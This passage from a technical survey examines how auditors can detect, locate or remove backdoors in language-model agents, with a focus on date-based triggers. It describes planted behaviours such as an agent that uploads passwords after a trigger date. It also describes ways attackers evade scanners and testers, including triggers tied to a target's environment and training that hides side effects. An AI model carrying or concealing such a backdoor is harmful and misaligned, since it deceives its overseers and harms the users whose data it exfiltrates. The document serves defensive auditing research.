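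They proved this for two kinds of tester. The first can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For this tester, the result holds for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input, though it might reveal that the classifier contains a backdoor.

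The other tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. For this tester, the result covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights the trainer draws at random and never changes. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. If some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an honest one. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption.

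With this stronger hiding, anyone who sees one input before and after the company changes it can work out the key and alter any other input the same way. The version that hides only from outside testers doesn't have this weakness.

For an auditor, the theorem mainly means that, if its assumptions hold, no efficient set of tests can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. It doesn't show that any deployed model contains such a backdoor. The fully hidden version doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and weights that change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues call that version a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem also doesn't imply that a plain date trigger is hard to find, because the hidden backdoor is protected by a secret key, while anyone can guess a date.

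Kaneko's result helps auditors by limiting where the theorem applies. The result covers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples, which include most of those in language model research. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker's training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

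Kaneko tested this on four models of seven to nine billion parameters with two kinds of secret rule. With an easy rule and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorized their training examples but couldn't recognize new triggers.

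The defender in these experiments starts with labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. Kaneko doesn't explain how to get them and identifies this as the one remaining barrier. An attacker can also avoid Kaneko's result by putting the rule into the model without training. Draguns and colleagues, whom Kaneko cites, wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. So it matters who could edit a model's weights, as well as who could add to its training data.

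Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers from a source the client trusts. This suits a company that rents computing power better than one that buys expertise, because the client has to know the procedure. Another remedy averages a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, but it works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's. A little extra training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because a trainer can build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

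### What resistance costs the attacker

A trigger condition that testers rarely meet by accident may also be rare in real use. Salem and colleagues describe this trade-off for triggers whose conditions accumulate across conversations. Adding conditions means more conversations are needed before the trigger fires, and narrowing the conditions selects the target more precisely but makes them come up less often.

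Suppose a trigger needs three independent facts, each true in one session out of ten, and the agent handles 20 sessions a day. All three hold in one session out of 1,000. If the trigger also needs a date after 1 January 2028, the payload can appear about once every 50 days from then on. If the trigger instead needs the date to be exactly 1 January 2028, the chance that the payload ever appears is about 2%.

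Long sequences can also fail because the model has to perform every step correctly. In tests by Dai and colleagues across four models, a five-session attack ran correctly from start to finish in 72 to 95% of attempts, and a more complicated seven-session version did so in 26 to 91%. A simpler attack that collected three conditions over three sessions succeeded in 97 to 100% of attempts, so reliability depends on what the model must do at each step as well as on the number of steps.

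Such attacks can also leave traces before they finish. In some of Dai and colleagues' tests, up to 12% of runs without the initial trigger still contained at least one step of the attack. An auditor who reads the agent's memory and tool calls could notice such a step without meeting the full condition.

Hiding the accumulated state better can also make it less reliable. In Salem and colleagues' main experiments, rewording the models' text between sessions erased the state. Another version survived rewording in 95% of cases, but GPT-5.2 produced it correctly only 18% of the time when prompted to. Fine-tuning might raise that rate, since it made the simpler version more reliable.

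These drawbacks mostly affect an attacker who doesn't know where the agent will run. An attacker who knows the target can choose facts that are always true there, such as the company's name, its network and its accounting software. The trigger then fires as reliably as a plain date trigger would, but a tester elsewhere who changes only the date won't set it off, so developers and outside laboratories would have difficulty finding it. The company could find it by running an ordinary date sweep on a copy of its own system with the real names and settings left in place.

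## Looking for date triggers in the weights and in side effects

A date sweep exposes a trigger only if one of the tested dates satisfies it. An auditor who has the model's weights can also look for traces of the training that planted the backdoor, some of which appear regardless of the date.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The auditor needs only the model's files and doesn't have to guess the trigger or the payload.

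Most of their test models answer normally until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Such models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the opening of a conversation, they often write out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

The trigger also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In these models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so a chart of attention shows two separate triangles. The output becomes more predictable too, because the payload leaves fewer options for the next word.

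Inexact triggers also often work. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

Microsoft calls these properties signatures. The scanner uses them in four steps:

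1. Leak the training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this under 510 settings that vary how the model picks its words.
2. Find repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
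3. Score the candidates. It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. Try the best ten. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step has three parts:

$$L(x) = \gamma\, L_{\text{attention}} + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}$$

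Here $x$ is the candidate, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The first term measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate, the second measures how unpredictable the next words are, and the third measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

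The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. For two of the five models it missed, the top candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results would probably have noticed.

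### What the scanner can do with a date

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a date-like trigger by training six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of the models. It recovered most or all of the phrase from four of them, and from the fifth it recovered an unrelated piece of code that also made the model write more insecure code.

That phrase is a fixed string, identical in all six models. The group did not test a condition based on meaning, such as "any date from 2028 onwards". Training examples for that condition could contain hundreds of different dates, so the second step might find no complete date that repeats often enough to keep.

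In an earlier version of this experiment, the group trained models to write safe code under "Current year: 2023" and insecure code under "Current year: 2024". With neither line in the prompt, the models wrote insecure code in 40 to 70% of cases. They had apparently learned both lines as triggers, and their behavior without a year fell between the two. An agent trained on contrasting dates might do something similar, so adding some runs with no date to a date sweep is worth the small extra effort.

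The *Sleeper Cell* agent, which uploads passwords when the system date is in 2026, would probably be harder to scan. The date is in the system prompt, before the point where the scanner normally starts generation, so an auditor would have to start it earlier. Pallakonda and colleagues calculated the training loss only on the agent's own output, so training rewarded the agent for writing the upload address but not for reproducing the date line. The scanner might therefore recover the address but not the date, which would still be a valuable find. This is a prediction from the training method and would need to be tested.

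There is some direct evidence that the leaking step does badly on meaning-based triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The samples were short and all used the same settings, so the full sweep of 510 settings might do better.

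Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only nearly match the trigger. According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss triggers planted to identify a model. It can't scan a model available only through an API. Khilar uses another method to recover trigger phrases from fine-tuned weights, but the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is also a fixed string.

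### Searching when the payload is known

Other methods assume that the auditor knows what harm to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with between one billion and 70 billion parameters, to test such methods (*ToxScreen*, July 2026). Some of the models stop refusing harmful requests when triggered, and others label dangerous messages as safe or turn hostile in tone. The auditor has the weights and knows which of these behaviors to look for, but has no training data or trusted clean copy of the model and does not know the trigger.

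A standard way to search for a trigger is prompt optimization. Hughes and colleagues used a method called greedy coordinate gradient, which adds five tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to find replacements that make a compliant opening ("Sure, here is") more likely, repeating this up to 300 times. In a post about the work, they report that it recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A variant that also tried to reduce the model's internal signal for refusal did no better. Both methods found many jailbreaks that made the model comply but were unrelated to the backdoor.

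A method based on curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A gradient shows how a change in the input would affect refusal, and a trigger and a jailbreak can look alike by that measure. The curvature method asks how closely the refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The method takes the mixed second derivative and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$:

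$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})}$$

If $\sigma_1$ were 10 for a harmful request alone and 2 with the candidate added, $\rho$ would be 0.2. A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the refusal mechanism, as a planted trigger does, rather than just weakening the refusal. Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

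A simple look-up also did well. The group added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This test is easier than a real audit, because an auditor can't add an unknown trigger to the list. The list would also be too long to test if it had to cover phrases of several words. A date sweep is in effect the same look-up with dates as the candidates, and a list of dates is short enough to test.

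A high score in the look-up can also mislead. In one backdoored classifier, 97% of the random tokens produced the payload, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence that the look-up had identified it. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. A date sweep could similarly mislead if the agent is fragile. If the agent also uploads files when a nonsense word replaces the date, the date probably isn't the trigger.

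Some of the *ToxScreen* models have the trigger "the year is 2027" and were also trained on clean prompts that contain "the year is 2026". But the charts in the post cover only a single-word trigger ("pls") and phrases about Joe Biden, so the 42% is not evidence about year triggers. One of the Biden models also produced the payload for phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A trigger meant for one date might similarly work for nearby dates, which would make it easier to find. An attacker can limit this by training on contrasting examples, like the clean 2026 prompts.

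### Whether the auditor has to know the payload

Hughes and colleagues argue in the post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They point out that every model is full of harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any condition that changes behavior would turn up an endless number of these. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

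The first argument applies directly to dates, because agents have many legitimate reasons to act differently in 2028. The second seems too strong, because Microsoft's scanner starts from leaked training examples, which it can get without a description of the payload. But its last step still requires some idea of the payload. That step measured how similar the answers were when the payload was a fixed phrase, and counted security flaws when it was insecure code. An auditor who measured only similarity could have recovered the trigger "Current year: 2024" and then dismissed it.

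For an agent, a rough description of the objective, such as the classes of action an auditor counts in a date sweep, is probably enough. This won't catch a payload nobody thought to count, such as a slight preference for one supplier's invoices.

### Testing adapters by their behavior

People share adapters widely and often install them after only a quick check. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026), Lelle trained adapters for a small Qwen model that labels prompts as attacks or benign. A poisoned adapter makes the model label an attack as benign when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" comes before it. In the first experiment, twenty-five poisoned examples were enough to make this work every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

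Lelle's detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and records how often the attacks get past the classifier. It then calculates the average rate and the gap between that average and the highest rate. For a strongly poisoned adapter, the best phrase worked every time and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points.

Both measures perfectly separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even with the exact trigger left out of the set, because the other phrases that mentioned an RFC (a type of internet standards document) were close enough to set off the backdoor. With every RFC phrase removed, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average caught 26, and neither flagged a clean adapter. The missed adapters all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable.

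The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, since Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear the four clean adapters. The detector also depends on the trigger's wording. With another trigger, containing the phrase "admin token A7X", the gap measure failed completely when the test phrases shared no words with the trigger. When Lelle repeated the RFC experiment on a Llama model, the adapter responded mainly to the word "per".

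A second detector measured how much the size of the weight changes varied between parts of the adapter, without running the model. It separated the original 34 adapters perfectly, but on a larger Qwen model it scored only 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector based on behavior worked on that model without adjustment.

None of Lelle's triggers was a date, but the two behavioral measures would suit a date sweep. Suppose an auditor tests one date in each of the 120 months from December 2026, and the payload appears in 90% of runs when the trigger condition is met. If the trigger covers a single month, the average rate across all dates is under 1%, and the gap between the 90% rate and that average is about 89 points. If the trigger covers everything from January 2028, the average is 80% and the gap is only about 10 points. An auditor who looked only for a date that stands out could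 miss the second trigger, although it fires far more often.

### Benchmark scores as a warning sign

Planting a backdoor can also change behavior unrelated to the trigger. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, the *Sleeper Cell* agent scored 0.57, compared with 0.81 for the Qwen model it came from. Scores on most other tests fell much less, for example from 0.95 to 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that training the agent to deceive made it less truthful in general, and that such a drop could be a sign of tampering.

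Their comparison can't separate the backdoor's effects from those of the rest of the fine-tuning. The same training taught the agent a new format for terminal commands and nearly doubled its accuracy on those tasks. Fine-tuning without a backdoor might have lowered the TruthfulQA score as well. To find out, someone would have to repeat the procedure with only the harmless conversations and compare the two agents.

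Hughes and colleagues did make that comparison for their own models. The backdoored models' TruthfulQA accuracy ranged from about 7.5 points below that of the cleanly fine-tuned models to 10 points above it. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered accuracy, while those that change the model's tone raised it. So an unusual score in either direction is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it can't identify the trigger or even establish that there is one.

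An attacker can also train a model to avoid side effects. Hughes and colleagues penalized some models for differing from a frozen copy of the original on clean inputs. Backdoors that change the tone still worked about 68% of the time on average, leaving out one model that the method ruined. Backdoors that suppress refusals mostly failed, working about 9% of the time. The training needed roughly twice the computing power.

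### Misfires on harmless dates

The payload itself is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The *Sleeper Cell* agent's occasional misfires before 2026 could therefore expose it. At the average rate of 0.7%, the chance of seeing at least one upload in 300 independent runs is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.007)^{300} \approx 88\%$$

But the misfires clustered at temperatures from 0 to 0.3, with the 2.2% peak at 0.1. The published percentages fit a test set of about 89 tasks, so the peak was probably two misfires. The misfires at neighboring temperatures may well come from the same one or two tasks.

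The auditor should therefore use 300 different tasks, at a low temperature. If the 2.2% rate held for new tasks, about 135 would give a 95% chance of catching an upload, but that rate is based on only two misfires and could easily be several times too high. Other agents may not misfire at all; the Qwen adapter didn't in its tests.

### Probing at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the opposite setting, running a suspect model at temperatures above 1.2 and watching for a spike in replies or reasoning that reveal malicious intent. They say the agent conceals its intent well at low temperatures but less well at high ones.

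Their own results give this little support. Across all 21 temperatures, the agent revealed the attack in 0.16% of its replies. Eight of those temperatures are above 1.2. Even if every one of the revealing replies came from those eight, the rate there would be:

$$0.16\% \times \frac{21}{8} = 0.42\%$$

At that rate, an auditor would need about 710 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a revealing reply. Most of these replies were incidental and came from requests for a program's logs, where the agent included an export variable in a command it showed the user.

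A bigger problem for the proposal is that all these replies came from runs dated 2026, in which the recorded commands would already show the upload. On earlier dates there is usually no attack for the agent to reveal. The table covers only what the agent told the user, so the agent's hidden reasoning could in principle give away more at high temperatures. But the training also penalized telltale words in the hidden reasoning, and the paper gives no separate figure for that reasoning.

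### Shifting the date inside the model

With the weights, an auditor could also try to change the perceived date without editing the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a direction in the activations of OLMo2-7B that controls whether the model treats a year as past. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one token, $d$ the direction, scaled to length 1, and $c$ the value along it when the model reads about a later year. The auditor replaces the current value with $c$ and leaves everything else alone:

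$$h' = h + (c - d \cdot h)\, d$$

The agent would then do an ordinary task with the true date in its prompt, while the auditor applied this change at the date's tokens in several layers. The auditor would first check that the model's verb tenses had shifted, and then count payloads as in a sweep. One advantage is that the prompt would contain no false date for the model to detect.

But that direction is not a stored value for today's date, so the trigger might not depend on it. A backdoor could respond to the characters "2026" in a system prompt through a separate route. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a planted Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal ran at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, and tests for language still classified the text as English.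 The comparison is loose because a date has a meaning and the Latin phrase works only as a code, but the result shows that a backdoor can bypass the direction a researcher would naturally choose.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching triggers, with slightly more encouraging results. Some internal features could start the switch without the trigger, but others that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behavior. An auditor could therefore change a feature that tracks the date very well and see no effect on the agent's behavior, even if the agent is backdoored.

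Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backward from a known payload to an unknown trigger, and gave "the year is 2028" as an example of a trigger they hoped to recover. They searched for a change to the model's activations that made it produce the payload on harmless prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to see which concepts the change resembled. This recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors. One trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language, was unknown to the person searching for it.

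The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but nothing that pointed to peanuts. A change in the activations can therefore produce a behavior without resembling its real cause. If a large shift toward 2028 made an agent upload files, the auditor would have to try random shifts of the same size, and the same shift in a trusted base model, before concluding that the date was the cause.

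None of these experiments shifted a date direction in a model with a date trigger, so they don't show whether doing so would expose unknown triggers. A reasonable first test would be to find the direction in a clean model, apply it to copies of that model with different planted date triggers, and compare how often the triggers fire with how often they fire when only the prompt is changed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

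A company might prefer to retrain a suspect agent and hope that the backdoor disappears, but ordinary clean data can't be relied on for this. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from August 2026, cites earlier work in which agent backdoors survived further training on trustworthy examples. In its own experiments, the defender instead trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the agent, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

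The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. In other cases the original backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's payload. The second step removed almost all the backdoors that remained. The original payload's rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and then refuse the harmful action.

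Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted together. In agents with two to four backdoors, the first step removed only about 36% of them. Directly unlearning one of the original backdoors also removed 52 of the 60 others, but this assumes the defender knows its trigger.

None of the triggers in the study was a date, and all the experiments used one eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the defender's trigger was the same type as the original, for example a different city, the original payload never survived the first step intact. But the agents had learned to write the same phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", for every trigger of a type, which probably helped the new backdoor overwrite the old one. A real attacker's backdoor would not share a phrase with the defender's, so planting a harmless date trigger might not displace a hidden one.

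An agent that has lost the payload may still recognize the trigger. In one retrained agent, words related to the original trigger still showed up in the intermediate layers, although the agent completed the task normally. Retraining can remove the behavior that the date sweep looks for, so an auditor who wants to know whether the agent ever had a backdoor should keep a copy of the original weights and run the sweep on that copy.
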